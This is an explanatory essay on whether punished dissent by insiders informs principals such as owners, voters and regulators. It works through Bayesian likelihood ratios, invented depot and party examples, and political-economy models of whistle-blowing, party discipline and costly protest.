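# Whether insiders' dissent informs decision-makers when dissent is punished

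## Principals, insiders and what a punished report can tell

People who work inside a political party, a company or a public agency often know what its leaders have done before voters, shareholders or regulators find out. Some of them object or report it, and many are punished for it. Punishment changes who speaks and about what, so it also changes what an outsider can conclude when somebody speaks and when nobody does. Economists and political scientists treat this as an information problem in which a decision-maker has to act on conduct she cannot see and depends on the word of someone who can see it but may suffer for talking.

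Suppose a delivery company has a van depot in another city. The depot manager must check every van's brakes each month but can save money by skipping the checks. A mechanic at the depot sees whether he does them. The company's owner is the *principal*, the person or body who must decide without seeing what happened. The manager is the *agent*, whose conduct the principal wants to know about, and the mechanic is the *insider*, who sees that conduct and can report it. Skipping the checks is a *hidden action*, meaning conduct that the principal cannot observe directly. *Dissent* is any objection the mechanic makes to it, whether to the manager's face or in a letter to the owner or a newspaper. *Discipline* is any penalty for dissent, from lost shifts to dismissal, whoever imposes it.

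The same roles also appear in government and business. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model a principal, an agent and a "monitor" (their word for the insider). The agent might be an official who collects bribes, a contractor who cheats on public works or an executive who breaches their duties to the firm. The penalties they list include colleagues shunning an honest official, harassment or defamation suits against whistle-blowers, and the risk that police officers suspected of talking to Internal Affairs will not get prompt support when they need it. At an AI developer, the insider may be a safety researcher and the principal a board or a regulator. The reason for a penalty can also be in dispute there. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three dismissed employees allege that OpenAI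 punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while the company says that they mishandled sensitive information.

Whether punished dissent "informs" the principal is three questions: how far one act of dissent should change the principal's mind, how far silence should change it, and how much better off the principal is for having the channel at all, counting both the months when the mechanic writes and the months when she does not. The argument that only people with good grounds will risk their jobs, so their word deserves more weight, is about a single report. It can be true of the same depot as the argument that fear leaves the people at the top uninformed, which is mostly about silence.

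### Bayes' rule for dissent and for silence

Bayes' rule settles how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives several versions, of which the one in odds is the easiest to use here. The odds of a fault are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Then:

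odds of a fault after dissent = odds before × (chance of dissent if there is a fault ÷ chance of dissent if there is none)

The fraction in brackets, the *likelihood ratio of dissent*, is the probability of dissent when there is wrongdoing or danger divided by its probability when there is none. For a medical test, the same quantity is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. If the ratio is 1, dissent does not change the principal's estimate of how likely wrongdoing or danger is.

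The ratio is useful in practice because people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree about how strongly the evidence bears on it. An owner who trusts the depot manager and a business partner who does not will start from different odds, but if they agree about how the mechanic behaves, they should multiply those odds by the same number. However, the mechanic's error rates, unlike a blood test's, depend on what she expects to happen to her, and the owner may not know what she expects.

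Silence has its own ratio, the chance of silence if there is a fault divided by the chance of silence if there is none. Weber (2009), in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, separates this ratio from the one for dissent for any signal that takes only two values. Given the initial belief, a principal needs only the ratio for dissent after receiving a report, and only the ratio for silence after receiving nothing. Weber also proves that if dissent carries no information, neither does silence. The two can still differ greatly in strength, because the belief after the signal, averaged over everything the signal might turn out to be, must equal the belief before it. Tamuz (2026) states this rule in general form in *The Value and Cost of Information*. If the mechanic writes once in two years, nearly every month is a silent one, so the chance of a fault in a silent month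 must be close to the chance in any month.

So rare dissent may be very strong evidence, even though the silence around it is very weak evidence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe the principal's difficulty when nobody has complained about an official: there may be no corruption, or threats may have silenced the people who would report it. They cite eBay's feedback system, where one analysis found that 99.1% of ratings were positive. They blame the threat of retaliation for making the ratings nearly worthless to buyers trying to judge a seller.

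### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that in any month there is a 10% chance that the depot has vans on the road with dangerous brakes. The mechanic usually notices, but in some months she mistakes good brakes for dangerous ones and writes to the owner about them. The example compares three regimes.

| Regime | Reports if there is a fault | Reports if there is none | Likelihood ratio of dissent | Chance of a fault after dissent | Chance of a fault after silence |
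|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no punishment | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 33% | 1.4% |
| B: punishment | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% | 7.3% |
| C: punishment mainly of true reports | 2% | 2% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 months, 100 have a fault. Under A, the mechanic reports 90 of those faults and sends 180 false alarms in the 900 sound months, so only 90 of her 270 letters, or one in three, are about a real fault. Her silence is very reassuring, because only 10 of the 730 silent months have a fault. Under B, the penalty cuts her letters to 39, but 30 of them are true, so each is far more credible. Her silence is far less reassuring, because 70 of the 961 silent months have a fault. Hearing nothing lowers the owner's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7.3%.

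Punishment in B cuts true reports to a third of their former number and false alarms to a twentieth, which makes dissent more credible. A penalty has this effect whenever it reduces false reports by a larger factor than true ones, as it may if a mechanic with only a suspicion is more easily deterred than one who has seen the worn pads. Dissent loses credibility when the penalty reduces true reports by the larger factor. In C, true reports fall to a forty-fifth of their former number and false ones only to a tenth. This makes the two rates equal, so the owner learns nothing from a letter or from the lack of one. A mechanic who writes under C may be as brave as one who writes under B, but her courage doesn't help the owner tell a true report from a false one.

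### What the channel is worth

A belief is useful to the owner only through what she does with it. Suppose a day's inspection costs 1 and will find and fix any fault. Meteorologists have studied the same choice for decades, with a storm in place of the fault. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* says that someone who wants to keep average expense down should act when the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

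Suppose first that a missed fault costs 5. The owner should then inspect whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%, and a letter raises it above that level under both A and B. Under A she pays for an inspection in 27 months out of 100 and misses a fault in one, so her expected loss is 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32 a month. Under B she inspects in 3.9 months out of 100 and misses a fault in seven, so her expected loss is 0.039 + 0.35 = 0.389. Without a mechanic it would be 0.50. Punishment leaves the owner worse off, even though each letter she gets is much more believable.

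If the loss from a missed fault is 2 instead, the chance of a fault needed to justify an inspection rises to 50%. A letter under A means only a 33% chance, so the owner ignores it, and her expected loss is 0.20, the same as without a mechanic. If she acted on the letters anyway, false alarms would raise the loss to 0.29. Punishment helps her in this case, because a letter under B means a 77% chance of a fault, so she inspects and her expected loss falls to 0.179.

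Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a formula that finds the bar in one step. Write r for the cost of acting divided by the loss from a missed event, and s for how often the event occurs. When acting every time would cost more than never acting, as it would in both of these cases, a warning is worth heeding only if its likelihood ratio exceeds

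(r ÷ (1 − r)) × ((1 − s) ÷ s)

The threshold is 2.25 if the loss from a missed fault is 5, and 9 if the loss is 2. The ratio of 4.5 under A exceeds only the lower threshold, while the ratio of 30 under B exceeds both.

The two results are consistent because the penalty suppresses both false alarms, which lead to needless inspections, and true reports, without which the owner misses faults. Which effect matters more depends on the cost of a missed fault. In this example, the owner does better with the frightened mechanic when that cost is between about 1.3 and 3.85, and with the free one when it is higher. Below about 1.3, even a letter under B is not worth an inspection.

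| Cost of a missed fault | No insider | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.179 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.389 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom row matters most for dangerous work. If a missed fault costs 20, an owner with no information inspects every month. Under A, the chance of a fault in a silent month is only 1.4%, so she can skip inspections in those months, which halves her expenses. Under B, the chance in a silent month is 7.3%, above the 5% at which inspection pays, so she inspects whether or not the mechanic writes. His letter is therefore worthless to her, even though it is right three times in four. Weber makes the general point that a signal has no value if it cannot change the decision.

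The value of weather forecasts also depends on the user. Richardson finds that, with one set of five-day rain forecasts, people whose cost of protection was about 0.3 of the loss got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those for whom it was below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Warnings can still be worth heeding when most of them are false. The villagers in Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* stop responding when around 67% of the alarms are false, apparently without having weighed the cost of responding against the loss from a wolf. Two in three letters are also false under A, but an owner who stands to lose 5 from a missed fault should keep reading them.

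Neither regime A nor regime B is better for every owner. The standard test of which signal is more informative comes from the statistician David Blackwell. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule can do at least as well with it. Such a signal also spreads beliefs at least as widely. Regime A spreads the owner's belief between 1.4% and 33%, and B spreads it between 7.3% and 77%. Neither range contains the other, so the test can't rank A and B. Tamuz notes that Blackwell's ordering is only partial. Both regimes are more informative than C, where the belief stays at 10%.

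The case for punishment in the middle of the price range can also fail when there is a second mechanic. Suppose the depot has two mechanics who each behave as in the table and make their mistakes independently. Their likelihood ratios then multiply (Tamuz gives the equivalent rule, that the logarithms add), and two letters under A raise the chance of a fault to 69%. An owner who stands to lose 2 from a missed fault can now inspect when both write, at an expected loss of 0.155. Under B her best policy is to inspect when either writes, at an expected loss of 0.167, so she does better without the penalty. This result depends on the mechanics' independence, because if one writes only because the other did, the second letter adds no information.

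These calculations hold the chance of a fault at 10%, but in practice it depends on how the manager behaves. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that when an insider's messages are informative, a principal who responds to them gives the agent a reason to behave. A manager who knows that the mechanic is too frightened to write may skip more checks. The calculations also leave out the effect of the punishment on the mechanic.

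### Who imposes the penalty

The example assumed its reporting rates. In a real organisation, whether discipline produces something like B or something like C, and so whether it makes dissent more believable, depends a good deal on who imposes it and what triggers it. A penalty for anyone who speaks, whether or not the report is true, can deter people with weak grounds or weak motives. A manager who punishes his own accusers has the most to gain from silencing true reports. An organisation that sets the penalty for its own members may have other aims altogether. Maravall (2003), in *The political consequences of internal party democracy*, observes that leaders in government want two things from their party: early warning of electoral trouble, which is reliable only if members fear no reprisals, and a united defence in public, which requires discipline. A penalty designed for unity may fall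 on true and false dissent alike, or on whichever is more embarrassing at the time.

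## Party activists as sources of information for voters

Members of a governing party see more of the government than voters do, but party leaders have the motive and the means to punish members who complain. Maravall concludes that voters usually can't learn about the government from what party members say or don't say, partly because voters themselves punish parties that argue in public. Several later models give more hopeful results, although in two of them party members tell voters nothing about the government's conduct.

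### One government, two principals

In Maravall's account, the government is an agent with two principals, the electorate and its own party. Voters can remove the government at an election. The party can remove its leader or deny politicians a nomination, and it selects its candidates before voters choose among those on offer. Maravall limits the argument to parliamentary democracies, where the party's power is considerable. He cites José Antonio Cheibub and Adam Przeworski, who counted 310 peaceful changes of prime minister between 1950 and 1990 and found that party politics or the collapse of a coalition caused 148 of them.

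Activists have good reason to watch the government closely. They spend their evenings on meetings and leaflets, few of them will ever get a job out of it, and they want policy in return. They read the election programme, which voters seldom do, and treat it as a contract. They have accepted some compromises to win votes, and they expect the leaders to carry out what was agreed. A voter could therefore use the party as her monitor. If the activists are content, the government has probably kept to its programme, but if a large part of the party turns against the government, she has grounds for suspicion.

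Voters want to know what the government is doing, but they also want it to be able to act. Open disagreement within the governing party gives voters more information, but conflict between factions may paralyse the government. Maravall calls this a trade-off between information and political capacity. Voters do best when party members debate openly, the government gives convincing reasons and the party then unites behind it. Maravall's Spanish example is the Socialist Party (PSOE), whose government reversed the party's earlier position on NATO. Felipe González, the prime minister, began explaining the change to members at the party's 1984 congress. He later won a referendum on it, and the party won the 1986 election. Such cases are rare, because leaders want both early warning and public unity from the same members.

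### Why unity and division are both hard to read

Most voters see only whether the party looks united or divided. Maravall gives three possible reasons for unity. The government may have kept its promises, or explained convincingly why it broke them. The members may not know what it did, or may have believed a misleading excuse. Or the members may know what it did and keep quiet because of party discipline. Division may arise because the government has broken its promises beyond what members will tolerate, because a faction of purists wants a more radical programme, or because ambitious politicians want the leaders' jobs.

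Some activists don't quarrel with a government that has broken its promises, because they are unaware of it or constrained by party discipline, while others quarrel with one that has kept its promises, out of purism or ambition. Both effects push the likelihood ratio of dissent towards 1, at which point voters learn nothing from a quarrel. The invented figures below assume an even prior chance that the government has kept its promises.

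| Party | Quarrels if promises broken | Quarrels if promises kept | Chance promises kept, after a quarrel | Chance promises kept, after quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members speak freely | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Discipline stops half of all quarrels | 30% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Discipline stops every quarrel | 0% | 0% | – | 50% |

If a party disciplines activists equally for justified and unjustified complaints, the ratio stays at 1.5, so a voter who hears a quarrel learns as much from it as before. But she hears fewer quarrels, and hearing none reassures her less than it used to.

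Activists may also keep quiet without being threatened, because they dislike the opposition so much. In a Spanish survey of February 1986, PSOE activists placed themselves at 2.93 on a left-right scale and the main conservative party at 8.74, a distance of 5.81. The distance was 4.75 for people who merely voted PSOE. Activists who think the alternative is that bad will forgive their own side a good deal. Maravall finds that members, despite their stronger views about policy, judged the government's performance more favourably than voters did. He attributes this to members' fear of the other side.

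### Insiders who conceal and purists whom voters discount

Party members who hold public office, or hope to, are often the best informed. If they learn of a hidden action that would anger voters, they can help to cover it up, which may protect their careers, or denounce it, which will probably damage them. Maravall expects them to speak only when silence would do them more harm than speaking. That tends to happen after journalists, judges or the opposition have already exposed the matter, when party members have less new information to give voters.

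The PSOE's 1990 congress met during a scandal over the wealth of the deputy leader's brother. Sixty-seven percent of the delegates held public office. The party had also changed its rules after 1979 so that on most votes each regional delegation's general secretary voted for the whole delegation, which prevented individual protest votes. Among voters who followed the congress, 41% thought it was pure propaganda.

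The deputy leader, Alfonso Guerra, answered calls for accountability with reprisals. José Rodríguez de la Borbolla, for example, lost both the presidency of the Andalusian government and his post as head of the regional party. Maravall's account is well informed, because he served in González's cabinet until 1988 and sat on the party's executive for most of the years from 1979 to 1994. But he also took a side. He quotes a document he wrote to González in September 1990, arguing that nobody should fear personal consequences for dissenting.

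Purists are harder to bribe or intimidate because they care more about policy than office. Maravall thinks that in normal times they may be the only members willing to tell voters that the government has gone back on its programme. But they are also the members whose views are furthest from those of most voters. If a faction objects to every compromise, its objection to the latest one is poor evidence that the government has betrayed voters. The economist Susanne Lohmann similarly discounts extremists in her models of political action. A leader may even use the purists' anger by telling voters that their interests must be in good hands if the radicals are walking out. Once the purists have left, fewer people in the party watch the leader closely.

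Maravall expects debate to inform voters when silence has become electorally damaging for members of the party's own elite, or when the leadership can't dismiss what the purists are saying. He adds that critics can influence a government's conduct only if the threat of a split is credible and leaders can't pass the dissidents off as opportunists or radicals.

The first circumstance may inform voters less than it seems to. British Conservative notables removed Margaret Thatcher as prime minister in 1990 because they believed she had become an electoral handicap. González's popularity had declined more visibly, but his colleagues never challenged him, and he led them to defeat in 1996. The Conservatives' revolt showed voters how party insiders rated Thatcher's chances at the next election, which is different from revealing something she had hidden. Opinion polls already gave voters a fair idea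 of her popularity.

### The survey evidence

Maravall's evidence that voters learn little from party quarrels comes mainly from two Spanish surveys. In November 1990, 39% of respondents said that disputes in the PSOE were due "a lot" to the personal ambitions of its leaders. By February 1994, after a run of scandals, 68% said so. The share who said the disputes were due "a lot" to internal democracy fell from 40% to 28%. Maravall concludes that the disputes gave voters no information, even when voters were worried about what the government was hiding.

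The answers don't quite establish that. Respondents could blame ambition and credit democracy at the same time, and between 20% and 34% gave no answer to one question or the other. More importantly, the questions were about the politicians' motives. A voter may think that two party barons are fighting over a job and still learn from their fight that the party has something to disagree about. The question about unity also changed between surveys. Interviewers asked in 1990 whether the party was united or divided, and in 1994 whether there were divisions between its leaders. The new wording may partly explain the apparent fall in perceived unity, from 66.1% to 14.2% of those who gave an answer.

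Maravall then uses regressions to estimate how perceived division affects support for the government. For Spain in 1990 (1,056 respondents), he controls for past vote and for whether people thought the government was corrupt and unresponsive to their needs. The coefficient on division is −0.828, so the odds of supporting the government were about 56% lower among people who saw the PSOE as divided. For Britain in the same year (970 respondents), he controls for views on redistribution and health spending. The coefficient is −1.156, so the odds were about 69% lower. Both effects are statistically significant.

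Causation may run the other way in these associations, since people who already support a party are more likely to think well of it. In Maravall's British data, the more attached people were to the Conservatives, the more optimistic they were about inflation and unemployment, and the happier they were with the National Health Service. Strong supporters probably saw fewer splits in the party too, and the British regression doesn't control for past vote or party loyalty. The Spanish regression is more convincing because it does control for past vote, although a disillusioned Socialist might still call the party divided because she no longer liked it. Experimenters can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which voters read about a rebel legislator.

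Even if division does reduce a government's support, that wouldn't show whether voters learn anything from it. Support would fall if voters learned from a quarrel that the government had broken its promises, but it would also fall if they learned nothing and simply disliked disorder. Telling these apart requires knowing whether voters punish division more when the government really has something to hide, which Maravall's regressions can't show. The Spanish figures slightly favour his reading, because division is still associated with lower support after he controls for perceived corruption and unresponsiveness, two of the things a quarrel might have revealed.

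Governments also lose support when they fall out with allies outside the party. In early 1979, strikes under Britain's Labour government put the Conservatives 18 to 19 points ahead within eight weeks, when 85% of people favoured a legal ban on picketing. In Spain, support for the PSOE fell by eight points in three months around the general strike of December 1988, though only 10% of Spaniards blamed the unions for the confrontation. Voters apparently punished both governments for fighting with their allies, regardless of which side the voters sympathised with. Maravall interprets this as a loss of trust in the agent. If so, conflict does give voters information, though it is crude.

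The argument later became a chapter in *Controlling Governments*, a book Maravall edited with Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca. In a review of the book, Urquizu (2008) reports that the chapter again finds that voters penalise very divided parties. Party organisation has a statistically significant effect only under proportional representation with closed lists, where the party fixes the order of its candidates. Urquizu suspects that this result may be weak because Maravall measured organisation by how parties select their candidates. In another chapter, Sánchez-Cuenca finds that Socialist voters punished the PSOE for internal disputes, but also when they thought its policies were inconsistent with its ideology. So at least some of the government's own voters cared whether it kept to its ideology, and activists who could tell them would have been useful to them.

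Closed lists give party leaders strong control over their members. Maravall finds that in parliamentary democracies between 1975 and 1995, a party's average spell in office was nine years and four months with closed lists, against four years and nine months with open ones. He takes this as a sign that discipline helps parties stay in power. But these countries differ in many other ways, and among those with closed lists, prime ministers were *less* likely to lose office where local parties had more say in choosing candidates. The figures are therefore weak evidence for controlling everything from the centre.

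### When rivalry makes a party easier to trust

Maravall looks mostly at what happens after a party has split. Caillaud and Tirole (2002), in *Parties as Political Intermediaries*, also consider how voters judge a party whose members could disagree but have not. In their model, a party regulates competition between like-minded factions so that voters can come to trust the politicians who stand for a given cause. They find that actual disagreements hurt the party at a general election, but that the possibility of disagreement improves its image.

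The invented figures above show how both can be true. When members speak freely, a quarrel lowers the chance that the government has kept its promises from 50% to 40%, while quiet raises it to 60%. When discipline stops every quarrel, quiet leaves the chance at 50%. Voters therefore have more reason to trust a calm party if it allows dissent. But averaged over quarrels and quiet, trust stays at 50%. The average rises only if the prospect of criticism makes leaders behave better, and Caillaud and Tirole argue that competition pushes politicians to perform better.

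Caillaud and Tirole also explain that rivals with no restraint may attack good platforms as well as bad ones, or compete on presentation at the expense of content. If members attacked only broken promises, still catching 60% of them, quiet would raise the chance that the government had kept its word to 71%. Some restraint on dissent can thus make it more informative, if it falls mainly on undeserved attacks. They add that, to be credible, a party must be able to avoid sharing out ministries and other spoils behind the scenes. Otherwise critics may be quiet only because somebody has bought them off.

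In this model, voters learn about the quality of the party's platform from its internal peace as well as its quarrels. This partly answers Maravall, whose regressions compare people who saw a divided party with people who did not. The comparison captures the harm a quarrel does but misses whatever a party gains, when its members are not quarrelling, from being known to tolerate dissent. However, that gain depends on voters knowing whether members are free to speak. In 1990, about two-thirds of Spaniards with an opinion thought the PSOE was united, although its rules made dissent difficult. Anyone who took that unity as a sign of real agreement gave the party too much credit.

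### Leaders who gain by giving up control

Maravall ends by warning that a party which helps voters hold its government to account will probably lose elections. Zudenkova (2012), in *A Rationale for Intra-Party Democracy*, finds that internal democracy can help a party's politicians keep their seats. In her model, a party has two legislators, each with a home district that wants its own project. The party divides a fixed amount of support between the projects, and each project's outcome depends on its share and on luck. The voter in each district sees the outcome but not the share. Before the party divides its support, she sets a standard and promises to re-elect her legislator only if the outcome meets it.

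The leaders want to hold both seats, so if they alone divide the support, they lean towards whichever voter is harder to please. Both voters therefore set the highest standard they can, and each project gets half the support. That isn't enough to meet the standard without good luck, so each member keeps her seat less than half the time, and the chance that both do is below a quarter.

Zudenkova then lets the members compete for the support by putting effort into influencing the party's programme. Setting an impossible standard now hurts voters, because a representative who has little chance of meeting it won't make the effort. Voters therefore ask for less. Each project still gets half the support, so voters are as well off as before, but their representatives keep their seats more often. Leaders who want to hold as many seats as possible will therefore choose this democratic arrangement.

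The voter in this model learns only how her district's project turned out. Party members report nothing to her, and internal democracy gives them a say in the programme but does not involve whistle-blowing. Zudenkova thus gives a reason to doubt that internal democracy must make a party lose elections, but she does not address Maravall's doubts about information. She also notes that leaders who care about a particular policy, or about enriching themselves, may prefer to keep control. Voters would presumably most like to hear about the leaders who want to enrich themselves.

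### Dissent that works because it costs votes

If division loses elections, it is puzzling that a leader's allies attack him in public, since they lose too if the other side wins. *Playing With Fire or Playing It Safe?* (Izzo 2019) opens with the left-wing minority of Italy's Democratic Party, who publicly called their leader, Matteo Renzi, a liar and an incompetent, even though he decided who went on the party's closed lists. Izzo also cites Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin, who found that British and German legislators with safer seats were, if anything, more likely to attack their leaders. The critics don't seem to have been mainly trying to please their own constituents.

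In Izzo's model, nobody, including the voter, knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing policy would suit her. She finds out by living under a policy. She learns more from an extreme policy, because the results are very good if it suits her and very bad if it doesn't, while a moderate policy gives middling results either way. A leader who is ahead therefore chooses a moderate policy, so that the voter learns nothing that might change her mind, but a leader who is behind needs her to change it and so gambles on an extreme one.

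Suppose a right-wing leader is in office and the voter will re-elect him if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that right-wing policy suits her. She puts the chance at 60%, so he is ahead. An ally who wants more extreme policies then attacks him in public. The voter dislikes divided parties, so she now requires a 70% chance to re-elect him. The leader will lose unless she learns that right-wing policy is good for her, so he adopts a more extreme policy, as the ally hoped. An attack that raised the requirement only to 55% would change nothing, and one that raised it to 100% would make him certain to lose, so he would have no reason to gamble on a more extreme policy. An ally more extreme than the leader therefore attacks only when the leader is ahead by a moderate margin, and only when both of them hold views extreme enough to make the change in policy worth the lost votes.

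In Izzo's model, the voter learns about her own interests from the results of the policy. She learns nothing about hidden conduct from the ally's attack, even though it loses votes for the ally's side, because the ally knows nothing that she doesn't. An objection can therefore hurt the person who makes it without being evidence for what it alleges. Izzo supports Maravall on this point, because in her model a divided party gives voters no reason to suspect broken promises. But she also finds that dissent can leave voters better off when it pushes a cautious leader into a policy from which they learn something useful.

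Her argument also makes Maravall's regressions harder to interpret. If allies choose to attack when the party can withstand it, divided and united parties differ in strength before any attack. Comparing them gives a biased estimate of how much division hurts a party, and Izzo says the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance.

### Party critics in two British referendums

*Should I stay or should I go?* (König and Lu, 2020) models party members who inform voters directly. A British prime minister promises to renegotiate the country's membership of the European Community or, later, Union, and to hold a referendum on the result. After winning the election, she chooses how much effort to put into getting good terms. Voters can't judge the terms themselves, but her party's rank and file can examine them, with some chance of finding out whether they are good, and then publicly approve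 or criticise them.

Voters should interpret a party's approval or criticism according to how mistrustful the party is. König and Lu describe a moderately mistrustful party as one that approves the terms unless it finds them bad, and a highly mistrustful party as one that approves them only if it finds them good. Suppose that good and bad terms are equally likely and that the party has an even chance of finding out which they are. If the moderately mistrustful party approves the terms, the chance that they are good rises from 50% to 67%. If it criticises them, they are certainly bad, because this party never criticises good terms. If the highly mistrustful party approves the terms, they are certainly good.

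König and Lu assume that voters also conclude that the terms are bad when the highly mistrustful party criticises them. But this party also criticises whenever it has found out nothing, and in this example it would criticise half of all good terms. Its likelihood ratio of dissent is only 2, so by Bayes' rule voters who hear its criticism should lower their estimate of the chance of good terms to 33%. The model therefore overstates how much voters can learn from the criticism of a party that was suspicious from the start. Maravall's difficulty with purists arises here too, although in this model their approval is very good evidence.

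König and Lu use the model to explain why 67% of voters backed Harold Wilson's terms in 1975 while 52% rejected David Cameron's in 2016. In their account, the Labour Party was satisfied with Wilson's terms, while Conservative critics showed voters that Cameron had achieved too little. Maravall, however, reports that a special Labour conference rejected Wilson's terms in April 1975, and that the debate gave voters plenty of information before they accepted the terms anyway. If he is right, the party's criticism did not persuade voters, and the 1975 case does not fit the model. Voters who expected the conference to object to almost any terms would have had little reason to change their minds.

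König and Lu offer an answer to Maravall's pessimism, since voters in their model learn from party criticism whether the government has done its job. Their evidence is two referendums, held in 1975 and 2016, and the sources disagree about what happened in one of them. Neither case involved much discipline, because both prime ministers suspended the convention that the cabinet defends a common position. Each time, seven cabinet members were free to oppose the terms in public.

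## Models in which the cost of speaking makes dissent more believable

Few insiders get the freedom to dissent that Wilson and Cameron gave their ministers, and several models start from the penalty that the rest face for speaking. In all of them, people with little to report stay silent to avoid the penalty. In the simplest version, everyone who speaks incurs the same penalty, k, whether the report is true or false.

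### The rule for speaking

Suppose the mechanic at the van depot values a repair to dangerous brakes at b, and that her letter raises the chance of a repair by p. She may also get a private gain, v, from writing, such as a reward or the pleasure of embarrassing a manager she dislikes. If she has seen a fault, she writes when

p × b + v > k

The left-hand side is her motive for speaking. If she knows the brakes are sound, there is nothing to repair, so her motive is only v. With b = 10, p = 0.5 and v = 1, her motive is 6 when she has seen a fault and 1 when she knows there is none, so any cost between 1 and 6 makes her letter proof of a fault. If she only suspects a fault and thinks it 30% likely, her motive is 0.3 × 5 + 1 = 2.5. A cost of 3 would stop her from reporting the suspicion but not a fault she had seen.

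The owner can't observe the mechanic's motive, so she has to consider the range of motives insiders might have. The two chances in the likelihood ratio of dissent are then the share of insiders whose motive exceeds k when there is a fault and the share whose motive exceeds k when there isn't. As in the earlier comparison of regimes A and B, raising k increases the ratio if it stops a larger proportion of false reports than of true ones.

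Suppose that insiders speak when their motive exceeds the cost of speaking, and that motives are spread evenly from 0 to 10 when there is a fault and from 0 to 4 when there is none. At a cost of 2, 80% of insiders speak if there is a fault and 50% speak if there isn't, a ratio of 1.6. Raising the cost to 3 reduces these shares to 70% and 25%, and the ratio rises to 2.8. The higher cost stops one in eight of the true reports and half of the false ones. At a cost of 4, there are no false reports.

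In the depot example, raising the cost of speaking from 2 to 3 makes a letter more informative and leaves silence just as reassuring to the owner. The chance of silence rises from 20% to 30% when there is a fault and from 50% to 75% when there isn't, so the ratio between the two stays at 0.4. The owner starts to lose information only when the cost goes above 4, because there are no false reports left to stop and every further increase stops true ones.

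### People whom no penalty deters

Now suppose that ten insiders in every hundred will speak whatever the cost and whether or not there is a fault, perhaps because they hate the manager. The other 90 speak only about real faults, and their motives are spread evenly from 0 to 5. If the cost of speaking is 1, 72 of these 90 report a fault. With the ten, that makes 82 people who speak when there is a fault, compared with ten when there is none, a ratio of 8.2. At a cost of 4, only 18 of the 90 report a fault, and the ratio falls to 2.8. At a cost of 5, only the ten speak, so the ratio is 1.

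The penalty changes who speaks. When there is a fault, raising the cost of speaking from 1 to 4 increases the ten's share of the speakers from 12% to 36%.

A real workforce probably contains both casual and determined complainers, so the table below combines the two examples. Of every 100 insiders, 10 always speak. The other 90 have motives ranging from 0 to 10 when there is a fault and from 0 to 4 when there is none.

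| Cost of speaking | Speak if there is a fault | Speak if there is none | Likelihood ratio of dissent | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 55% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 32.5% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 64% | 10% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 37% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |

A penalty makes dissent more believable while it is deterring casual complaints, but less believable once it can deter only sincere ones. Whether a given penalty helps therefore depends on why people make unfounded reports. It will discourage someone with a vague suspicion or a mild grudge, but it won't do much to discourage Maravall's purists, whom he describes as hard to intimidate.

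Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, studies a leader who faces many citizens with private information about a policy. Protesting is a burden to them, and the leader bases her decision on how many do it. Some extremists protest whatever they know, to push her towards their preferred policy. Others stay at home whatever they know, because they hope to benefit if she stays uninformed. Many moderates also stay at home, because they are nearly indifferent between the policies and protesting isn't worth the trouble. The leader learns only from moderates who care enough to protest but whose decision depends on what they know. She subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the turnout and changes the policy if the remainder passes a threshold.

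Lohmann's leader has an advantage over the depot owner because she can count protesters. Suppose a hundred mechanics all had a view of the same brakes, and exactly ten of them always complained. At a cost of 4, the owner would expect 28 letters if the fault were real and ten if it weren't. She could easily tell the two situations apart, even though a single letter from an unknown mechanic has a ratio of only 2.8. But she can't subtract the zealots' letters when nobody knows how many zealots there are, and a leader who wants to ignore a protest has good reason to exaggerate their number. Donald Trump, for example, claimed that somebody had paid the people who protested against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court.

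Even if the leader knows exactly how many people acted, she can't learn what the silent people know. When the cost rises, more moderates decide that acting isn't worthwhile, and the extremists' behaviour still doesn't depend on their information. Lohmann shows that costly action can inform a leader, but not that a higher cost informs her better.

### When speaking is free and tells nobody anything

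In some cases, removing the cost of speaking would also make dissent uninformative. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) models a policy-maker who observes the turnout at a protest in favour of a change. Each citizen has imperfect private information about whether the change is a good idea. The cost of joining includes time and possible repercussions, but it is negative for some people because they enjoy protesting. A random number of activists join regardless, so the policy-maker can't be sure what the turnout means.

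Suppose each hint is right 60% of the time. Citizens want the change if it is more likely than not to be good, but the policy-maker wants to be 75% sure. A citizen's attendance matters only if turnout leaves the policy-maker undecided, which means it has already brought the estimated chance that the change is good to 75%. A citizen whose own hint is unfavourable would then put that chance at 67%. This is still above the 50% she requires, so she wants to tip the decision and joins if joining is free. Because everyone reasons this way, turnout would be just as high if the change were a bad idea, so the policy-maker ignores the crowd.

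This problem goes away when costs differ between people. At the tipping point, a citizen with a favourable hint puts the chance that the change is good at 82%, so she expects more from it than a citizen with an unfavourable hint and will accept a higher cost to bring it about. Some people therefore join only if their hint is favourable, and the size of the crowd then depends on whether the change is good. The rule for speaking rests on the same reasoning, that people with better grounds have a stronger motive to speak.

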